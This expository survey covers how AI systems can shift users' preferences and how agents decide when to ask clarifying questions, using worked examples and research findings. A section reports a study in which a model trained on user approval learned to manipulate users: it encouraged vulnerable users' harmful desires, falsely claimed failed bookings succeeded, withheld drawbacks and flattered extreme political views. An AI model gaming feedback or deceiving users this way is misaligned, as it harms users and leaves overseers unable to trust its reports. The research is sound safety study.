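$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A policy is best by a given $\theta$ if it has the highest expected total of $R_\theta$ over every step, including those at which the person is in some other cognitive state. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every $\theta$ the person might come to have. Maya's mornings are ambiguous because different drinks are best by her two possible tastes. If coffee were best by both, there would be no ambiguity, even if its reward were higher by one than by the other.

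Carroll and colleagues argue that treating Maya's taste as part of the state, with a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which taste to use when valuing each morning's drink. The obvious choice is the taste she has that morning, but under that rule the system changes her taste.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of their examples, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his original views or keeps them.

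| Who judges the step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it, so no policy is best according to both sets of preferences.

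Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment, an objective that Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*:

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The original Bob judges the first act of influence, so it scores −100. The conspiracy theorist judges every later one, so each scores 100.

| Number of steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
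|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system maximizes its objective by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, when a particular action is certain to change the person's reward function from one to the other and nothing can reverse the change. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. A one-off loss to the person, however large, only increases the horizon needed.

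To accept the result because Bob gains more than he loses, we must assume that satisfaction adds up over time and that the two versions of Bob score their lives on the same scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Changing the scores does not solve the problem either. If the original Bob could make his objection large enough to outweigh any future benefit, the conspiracy theorist could raise his approval in response, and this could continue indefinitely.

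### Keeping to the original preference

A system could instead judge every step by the preferences the person had at the start. It would then leave the original Bob alone, which seems right. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifted back to his original views, it would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because the system would have kept him in a state where he asks for more conspiracy theories.

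This objective does not remove the incentive to change people either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one, he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

Another example shows why a better rule is hard to find. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she does not want to be nudged, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give this case the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no rule based only on the numbers can do both. The designer could add whatever distinguishes the two cases to the model,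 but would have to know in advance what that is for every kind of influence a system might have.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, Bob starts with his original views unless it says otherwise.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him if the horizon is longer than two steps | Rewards any change that makes the person easier to satisfy later |
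| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Converts him, even over one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps an existing conspiracy theorist as he is | Locks preferences in, and makes the poet miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Cannot aim for better preferences than those, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
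| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with any change to how their preferences develop forbidden | Leaves him alone | Forbids good influence too, and often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, but keeps an existing conspiracy theorist as he is | Can still reward harmful influence, and makes the system less capable |
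| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Someone has to choose, and serving those preferences can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues liken the usual form of RLHF for language models to final reward. People compare responses after reading them, so a flattering or persuasive response has already affected the person who scores it.

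ParetoUD is their own proposal. "UD" stands for *unambiguously desirable*, which means that every $\theta$ the person could reach rates the policy $\pi$ at least as highly as a policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

The system then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy can beat for one $\theta$ without being worse for another. It may change the person, but only in ways that all their possible selves accept. The tired Diana objects to every nudge, so the trainer never nudges her. "Doing nothing" can also be hard to define, since a news feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

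Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The researchers also assume that the system knows all the person's possible reward functions and how its actions change them. Real systems would know much less, which makes the problem harder. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

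### Looking less far ahead

If long horizons make it worthwhile to change people, a system could plan over shorter ones. This would keep it from converting the original Bob, since doing so is not worthwhile within two steps. It would also rule out any influence that takes longer than the horizon.

But a system with a short horizon can miss the harms of its influence. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline earns more reward now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait because the lost trust only counts over a longer horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons in its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait. The best horizon therefore depends on whether the harm comes early or late, and a system that can influence people in many ways will face both kinds of harm.

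### When is influence legitimate?

Another answer is to judge how a preference changed as well as what it changed to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) applies this idea to testing. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

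Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, propose a standard based on the person's own values. An interaction disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less in line with their values. A system can change someone's behaviour without doing any of these. The standard could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, if the conspiracy theories are false and Diana does value exercise. But it is hard to apply, because a system that sees only a conversation usually can't tell what the person's values are. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measure whether a conversation has the potential to disempower someone, rather than whether it did.

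Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue for governing how preferences form. They draw on psychology and economics to argue that preferences come in layers, from passing wants to goals, identity and lasting values, and that people partly construct them by acting. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A system that people use every day will therefore shape what they want, even if no one intends it to.

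Their system still tries to improve the person's well-being, but only through policies that meet five conditions:

- *Inner coherence*: it does not set the layers of a person's preferences against one another, for instance by feeding an urge that undermines a commitment.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person, looking back at the end, does not reject what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: it does not change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
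- *Epistemic integrity*: it does not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open, an idea that other researchers use to replace preferences as the target.

Bounded influence, for instance, compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

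$$\sum_{t} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \leq B$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two and $B$ is the total influence allowed. A separate limit applies at each step. Unlike ParetoUD, this condition does not require every possible self to agree, and the baseline can be something other than inaction. For a system that teaches, the baseline could be what a human tutor would do.

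These conditions could treat Bob and Diana differently. Epistemic integrity would stop the system from telling Bob falsehoods, and using an ordinary human trainer as the baseline would leave room to nudge Diana. Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob by itself, because once converted he approves of his conversion, as he does under final reward. The answers come from facts and judgements that the designer adds. Kanwal and Tran leave the hardest of these open, including how to measure the layers, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use. They have not tested the proposal, but it makes the designer state choices that an ordinary reward function would hide.

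### Training language models on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on approval leads language models to influence users in harmful ways. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users.

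| Type of conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage the desire |
| Booking travel or tickets | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
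| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy chats it appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It showed no difference from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

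Two remedies worked only in part. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training set, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model often helped. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to catch.

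Only the advice task closely resembles Bob's case, because in it the model first influences the user and then gets better ratings. Williams and colleagues say this task makes the unrealistic assumption that users enjoy the harmful action. In the therapy chats, the model exploits desires that users already have. In the booking task, it exploits what users cannot see, as in Lang and colleagues' example of hidden installation failures. The study is therefore better evidence that models learn to game feedback than that they learn to change preferences. It involved no real users, and the models planned over only one or two steps. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to bring out more harmful behaviour.

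### What happens with real users

Meta has since trained a model on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot responses would get a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of responses got one. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward, and a version with moderate weight received 9.7% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety. The tone became bubblier, and too much weight on hearts led the model to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This is the gaming of feedback that Williams and colleagues predicted, in a much milder form. The test did not measure whether users' preferences changed.

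Users also sometimes approve of conversations that could harm them. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes gave higher scores to more disempowering responses. Training on such ratings would not reliably discourage these responses.

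The most direct evidence that using AI changes what people want comes from experiments on emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared whichever partner people had initially preferred.

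In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The researchers assigned the type of topic at random. Before and after the study, they asked participants whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. Participants could choose both.

| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
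|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

This is influence by Carroll and colleagues' definition, because people's preferences developed differently from how they would have without the system. But it isn't necessarily manipulation, since people in the shorter experiments found the AI more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, and may just have learned something about it. The results are also based on what people said they would choose, not on whom they later turned to.

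Even so, the findings suggest how training could strengthen the effect. Participants whose ChatGPT conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards, although this is only a correlation. Han and colleagues found that users tend to give heart reactions to warm, encouraging responses, so a company that trained on those reactions could unintentionally shift people's preferences towards AI. None of these studies tested that whole sequence.

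It is also unclear how long such changes last. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that some effects of manipulative wording on people's behaviour lasted at least a week, and that people repeatedly exposed to it recovered less. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day trial of personalised models with 992 people, reports that there is little evidence on how personalisation shapes users and that some earlier work covered only short periods.

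*PRISM-X* (2026) found that what people say they want from AI changed little over about 22 months. The researchers showed 530 people their earlier answers about how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing an old answer probably encourages people to agree with it. Broad principles may also stay the same while everyday habits change. For example, someone may still want an AI to be honest and polite but have started taking their personal problems to it.

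## How can a system decide when to ask?

Asking is often the simplest way to find out what someone wants, but every question takes time and attention. Current agents often ask when they don't need to or stay silent when they should ask. One way to decide is to weigh the expected benefit of an answer against how much the question would disrupt the person. Another is to choose an error rate that people will accept, and ask whenever the system can't narrow its options to one without exceeding that rate.

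### The value of an answer

The *value of information* is how much better a person can expect to do if the system learns something before it acts. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the user wants $\theta$, and $U(\theta, a)$ the worth of action $a$ to a user who does. Acting at once is worth

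$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

Each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$ would change the belief to some $b_y$, so the question is worth

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The system should ask if this exceeds the cost of the question.

Suppose Maya wants more of "the good coffee", and the system is 70% sure that she means the dark roast and not the light one. The right bag is worth 10 to her and the wrong bag nothing. Buying the dark roast is worth 7 on average and a reliable answer would raise that to 10, so the question is worth 3. If an interruption costs her 1, the system should ask. Other circumstances change the decision:

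| Situation | Worth of acting now | Worth of asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sure, and the wrong bag is worth nothing | 7 | 9 | Ask |
| 95% sure, and the wrong bag is worth nothing | 9.5 | 9 | Act |
| 95% sure, but the wrong bag does harm worth −20 | 8.5 | 9 | Ask |
| 70% sure, but she can swap the wrong bag at a cost of 2 | 9.4 | 9 | Act |

A system that asked whenever it was less than 90% sure would get the last two rows wrong, because it would ignore how bad a mistake would be and whether Maya could undo it.

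Many methods use *information gain* instead, which is the expected drop in uncertainty, usually measured in bits. Asking about the roast would gain 0.88 bits. Suppose the system also thinks the coffee is equally likely to be for Maya or for guests, and she would want the same bag either way. Asking who it is for would gain a full bit, but the answer would not help because it could not change the purchase.

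### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate the probabilities, imagine the user's possible answers and update its estimates for each one. They tested this on guessing games that mixed animals, where a right answer was worth 1, with medical diagnoses, where it was worth 10. The rival methods asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a fixed level of confidence, and the researchers tuned them separately for each cost. These are the average scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

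| Cost of each question | Value of information | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

In the last row, the calculation did worse than never asking. With accurate probabilities, that could not happen on average, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. Across all their tasks, their method still matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions.

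*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user can correct the system afterwards, as in the last row of Maya's table. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, its method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many.

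On ambiguous factual questions, a version that used information gain was about as accurate but asked more questions. When users could correct wrong answers, the original version was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think did not have the same effect. They generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort rose, apparently because they spent the extra effort working out the answer rather than checking whether they had understood the request.

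### Training a model to ask good questions

These methods do new calculations for every request. Two methods from 2026 instead reward information gain during training, so that the model learns to ask useful questions.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model called the Clarifier, which works alongside an agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, the Clarifier looks at the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent. In training, its reward depends on how much the exchange helps it predict the user's true goal:

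$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\right]$$

$G$ is a written statement of the goal, $L$ its length in tokens, $x$ the history so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. After 200 training steps the average reward was about 0.15, meaning an exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more probable on average. The Clarifier gets zero reward if it asks nothing, and can get a negative reward for a pointless question because the distracting text makes the goal harder to predict. The simulated user in training revealed details only in reply to specific questions, so the Clarifier could not earn reward by asking vague ones.

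The model trained on shop tasks from τ-bench, a test in which agents use software tools to serve simulated customers. On 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, it raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model almost five times the size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate to 23.0%.

The gain looks small partly because ambiguity caused few of the failures. Even with full instructions from the start, one of the five agents succeeded on only 18% of tasks. It succeeded on 15.4% with vague instructions and 17.8% with the Clarifier, which therefore closed most of the gap between vague and full instructions. When Deng and colleagues varied the number of questions allowed, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell.

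The second method, CIGAsk, separates how to ask from when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A frozen copy of the model does the scoring, so that the standard does not shift as the model learns. A separate reward depends on whether people had labelled the original request ambiguous:

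| Request | Model asks | Model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

One test used questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" for a table that covers two years. A model that Li and colleagues had only prompted to ask requested "more context", got no useful information and gave a wrong figure. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. Removing the rewards one at a time shows what each contributes. Accuracy here is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

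| Training | Accuracy | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the reward for how to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

CIGAsk asked about only 26% of clear requests, but clear requests are far more common than ambiguous ones. If 16% of the test requests were ambiguous, as in the training data, about three in five of its questions were unnecessary. Its penalty for a needless question is also the same whether the user is choosing a film or moving their savings. Both methods learn how to obtain information, but neither reward accounts for how much harm a mistake would do.

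### Asking to meet an error rate

Calculating the value of a question requires a probability for each thing the person might want. *Conformal prediction* does without that. It turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, even if the scores are poor. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model:

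1. The model suggests four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability, which serves as its score.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The threshold comes from past cases in which someone recorded the right option. For each case, the designer computes a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly. With $N$ cases and an accepted error rate $\epsilon$, the cut-off $\hat{q}$ is the score in position

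$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 cases and an error rate of 10%, that is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$. Suppose the 19 scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The 18th is 0.70, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - 0.70 = 0.30$.

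Maya now makes two requests:

| Option | "Get more of the good coffee" | "Get more of the coffee I had today" |
|---|---|---|
| Dark roast | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Light roast | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Decaf | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Instant | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Not listed here | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| What the robot does | Asks "dark or light?" | Buys the dark roast |

This works if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked. The robot drops the right option only if the new score takes one of the top two places, which happens two times in 20. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model leads to a lower threshold, larger sets and more questions.

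Calibration can therefore expose overconfidence that belief tracking alone cannot detect. When Maya drank coffee out of habit but would have enjoyed tea more, the system became almost certain that she preferred coffee. If someone had recorded what she really wanted on those mornings, the right answer would have had a score close to 1 every time, so the threshold would have dropped almost to zero and the system would have asked. That record would have to come from a source other than her choices.

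### What the guarantee covers

Formally, the set $C$ contains the right option $y$ with probability

$$P(y \in C) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

This probability is an average over new cases and the draw of calibration cases, so the robot's chance of being right about a particular request can differ from 90%. If 80% of Maya's requests concern drinks and 20% concern medicine, a robot that always keeps the right drink but keeps the right medicine only half the time still meets the 90% target. The error rate also counts all mistakes equally, whereas the value of information would rise with the danger of a mistake.

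A calibration set can also be unrepresentative by chance. With only 19 cases, about one set in 100 would leave the robot keeping the right option less than 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold so that the promised rate would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. Labelling 400 single-step cases took about an hour and a half.

For plans with several steps, each calibration sequence gets the lowest probability the model assigned to any of its correct steps. The same threshold then covers the whole sequence at the chosen rate, even though each step affects the next.

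Even when the set contains the right option, the task will be finished only if the person picks that option, or supplies it if it was not listed, and the robot can carry it out.

### Results on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food over several steps, with a 75% target, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with an 85% target. In one kitchen task, the robot was asked to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one. The alternative method in the table adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total. The researchers chose that total so that both methods would plan equally well.

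| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Fixed total | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Fixed total | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for planning and asked less than the alternative, though it still asked in two-thirds of the kitchen tasks. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on a list, 87% of the kitchen plans were still right, but KnowNo asked more often, in 86% of the tasks.

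In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks, below the 85% target, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this weakness. Its robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A model that handles images and text then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If calibration leaves one movement, the robot carries it out, and if it leaves several options, the robot asks. If only "none of the above" is left, the robot asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the correction.

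To make the scores more useful, the model first lists what the user might mean. If the instruction is to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", the list covers both left-handed and right-handed users, even if all ten movements go to the right. Without this step, the sets became too large or left out correct options too often. Conformal prediction needs no belief about what the user wants, but a reasonable one can reduce the number of questions.

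With a target of 85%, this method kept the right options often enough and asked for help less often than the other scoring methods. On ambiguous instructions, it raised success by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version, a difference of only three trials in 20. Another successor, *CoFineLLM* (2025), fine-tunes the language model itself to produce smaller sets of options, which reduces requests for help.

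### When new cases stop resembling old ones

Calibration assumes that future requests resemble those in the calibration set. If Maya starts ordering for an office, the right option may fall below 0.30 far more than 10% of the time, and the procedure will not detect the change. *INSIGHT* (2025), which studies when robots should ask for help, notes that the guarantee formally holds only if the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution.

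*C-GRPO* (2026) bounds the loss by the *total variation distance* between old and new cases, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. At a distance of 0.2, a 90% rate could fall as low as 70%. In tests on language models, the actual loss was smaller than the bound. But the distance is rarely known for a deployed system.

Several methods adapt the calibration to a change, each at some cost:

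- *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new prompt. This helps only if some of them do.
- *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) allows for a changed mix of known groups. When the change is mild, its sets can be larger than necessary, which in a system like KnowNo would mean extra questions.
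- *When Environments Shift* (2026) generates artificial data to represent the new conditions. It handles a single shift and leaves repeated ones to future work.

Yuan and colleagues calibrate again whenever their robot has learned from corrections, since its own behaviour has then changed.

A different approach adjusts the cut-off after every case. If $e_t$ is 1 when the set missed the right option and 0 otherwise, the update is

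$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \epsilon)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05 and a target of 10%, a miss lowers Maya's threshold from 0.30 to 0.255, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. Nine successes raise it back to 0.30. The threshold cannot drift far, because a robot that keeps every option never misses. The average error therefore approaches 10% however the cases change, and after 1,000 cases it is within about two percentage points of the target.

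This version no longer guarantees anything about the next case, or about the weeks just after a change. A system could meet the long-run target by offering every option nine times and none the tenth time. It also has to learn of its misses, including those made when it acted without asking, and Maya may drink the wrong coffee without complaining. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) addresses feedback that arrives only some of the time. In the paper, a robot asked for more help when the person teaching it to wipe a whiteboard switched from straight lines to zigzags.

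The value of asking also depends on whether the system allows for changing preferences. After Maya has chosen coffee 20 times, a system that assumes her taste is fixed assigns almost no value to asking what she wants. If the system assumes a 5% chance that her taste switches before each choice, asking is worth about 0.1 on an ordinary morning. It becomes worthwhile the morning after she picks tea, when her behaviour is hard to explain and the value of asking rises to about 0.7.

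### When asking does not help

A question can offer only the readings the system has thought of. If Maya means a coffee from a shop the system does not know, a choice between dark and light roast won't identify it. KnowNo's "not listed here" option helps only when the model gives it enough probability to pass the threshold. Dong and colleagues limit their system to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable, which makes this failure more likely. An open question such as "which coffee do you mean?" would let Maya supply the missing reading. Neither kind of question would reveal an unstated price limit if every option the system is considering costs too much.

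People also may not know the answer. Maya may remember a red bag but not the name of the roast. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, asked 1,200 people which features of everyday objects were most memorable. Printed text and colour usually ranked high, and size and material low. Their robot asks about the feature with the highest information gain and breaks ties in favour of the more memorable one. In an online test, people's answers to a single question identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when a model worded the question freely. The participants were looking at a picture of the objects, so answering from memory in another room would probably be harder.

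Wrong answers weaken KnowNo's guarantee. If a robot with a 90% target asks in two-thirds of cases and people answer one question in ten wrongly, its success rate could fall to about 83%. A system that knows how common wrong answers are can account for them when it calculates the value of information. In the first row of the table about Maya's coffee, a reliable answer was worth 3. An answer is worth 2 if she is wrong 10% of the time, 1 at 20% and nothing at 30%. Interrupting her subtracts 1, so asking stops being worthwhile at 20%.

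Frequent questions could push people towards that point, as they begin to answer without thinking. The simulated users in the Clarifier and CIGAsk experiments never tired of questions, so those results leave out this effect. Claude Code's users turn off manual approval more often as they gain experience, which suggests that patience with routine checks runs out. If so, assessing each question separately, as Dong and colleagues do, underestimates the harm of asking, because a question about coffee today can make Maya less careful when the system asks about something important tomorrow.

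## Can a system act well without assigning probabilities to preferences?

The value of asking a question depends on the probabilities the system assigns to preferences, and those start from a prior that someone has to choose. If the evidence cannot distinguish two candidate preferences, the choice between them will always depend on the prior. Two approaches need no prior. One keeps a set of preferences that fit the evidence and looks for a policy that is tolerable under all of them. The other learns which responses work by trying them and observing the results.

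### Keeping the worst loss small

Suppose the system has to bring Maya a drink without asking. A coffee drinker values coffee at 10 and tea at 0, a tea drinker values tea at 10 and coffee at 0, and both value juice at 6. If the probability that Maya is a coffee drinker is $p$, coffee is worth $10p$ on average and tea $10(1-p)$. A system that maximises expected value therefore brings coffee when $p$ is above 60%, tea when it is below 40%, and juice in between.

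A system without probabilities can compare regrets instead. Coffee loses 10 if Maya prefers tea, and tea loses 10 if she prefers coffee. Juice loses 4 either way. The *minimax regret* rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is juice.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this rule to whole policies. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that fit everything the system knows, and $V_r(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. The largest regret of a policy is

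$$\text{MR}(\pi) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big[ \max_{\pi'} V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi) \Big]$$

The bracket measures how far $\pi$ falls short of the best policy for $r$, and the outer maximum gives the largest shortfall over every $r$ in the set. If the chosen policy's largest regret is $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$, whichever reward function in the set is true. Maximizing expected value does not limit the loss in a particular case this way.

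The drawback of minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each candidate is. If Maya is 99% likely to be a coffee drinker, coffee is worth 9.9 on average, but the rule still selects juice, worth 6. Evidence can change the choice only by removing a candidate from the set. The Boltzmann formula gives every choice a nonzero probability, so strictly speaking, the tea drinker stays in the set however many times Maya chooses coffee.

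In practice someone has to choose a cut-off. One that needs no prior is to drop a candidate when Maya's choices would be too unlikely under it. If a tea drinker picks coffee over tea on 12% of mornings, two coffees in a row have a probability of 1.4%. A 5% cut-off then removes the tea drinker, and the system brings coffee. (Conformal prediction could also supply the set, given enough labelled cases.)

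A clear advantage of this kind of cut-off over Bayes' rule is that it can reject every candidate, which shows the designer that the model is wrong. When Maya drank coffee from habit on 60 mornings out of 100, Bayes' rule gave almost all the probability to the wrong taste. The cut-off would have removed both candidates, because 60 coffees are very unlikely from either a coffee lover or a tea lover. But it would not expose the error if habit happened to produce the percentage that the wrong candidate predicts.

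### Why regret and not the worst outcome?

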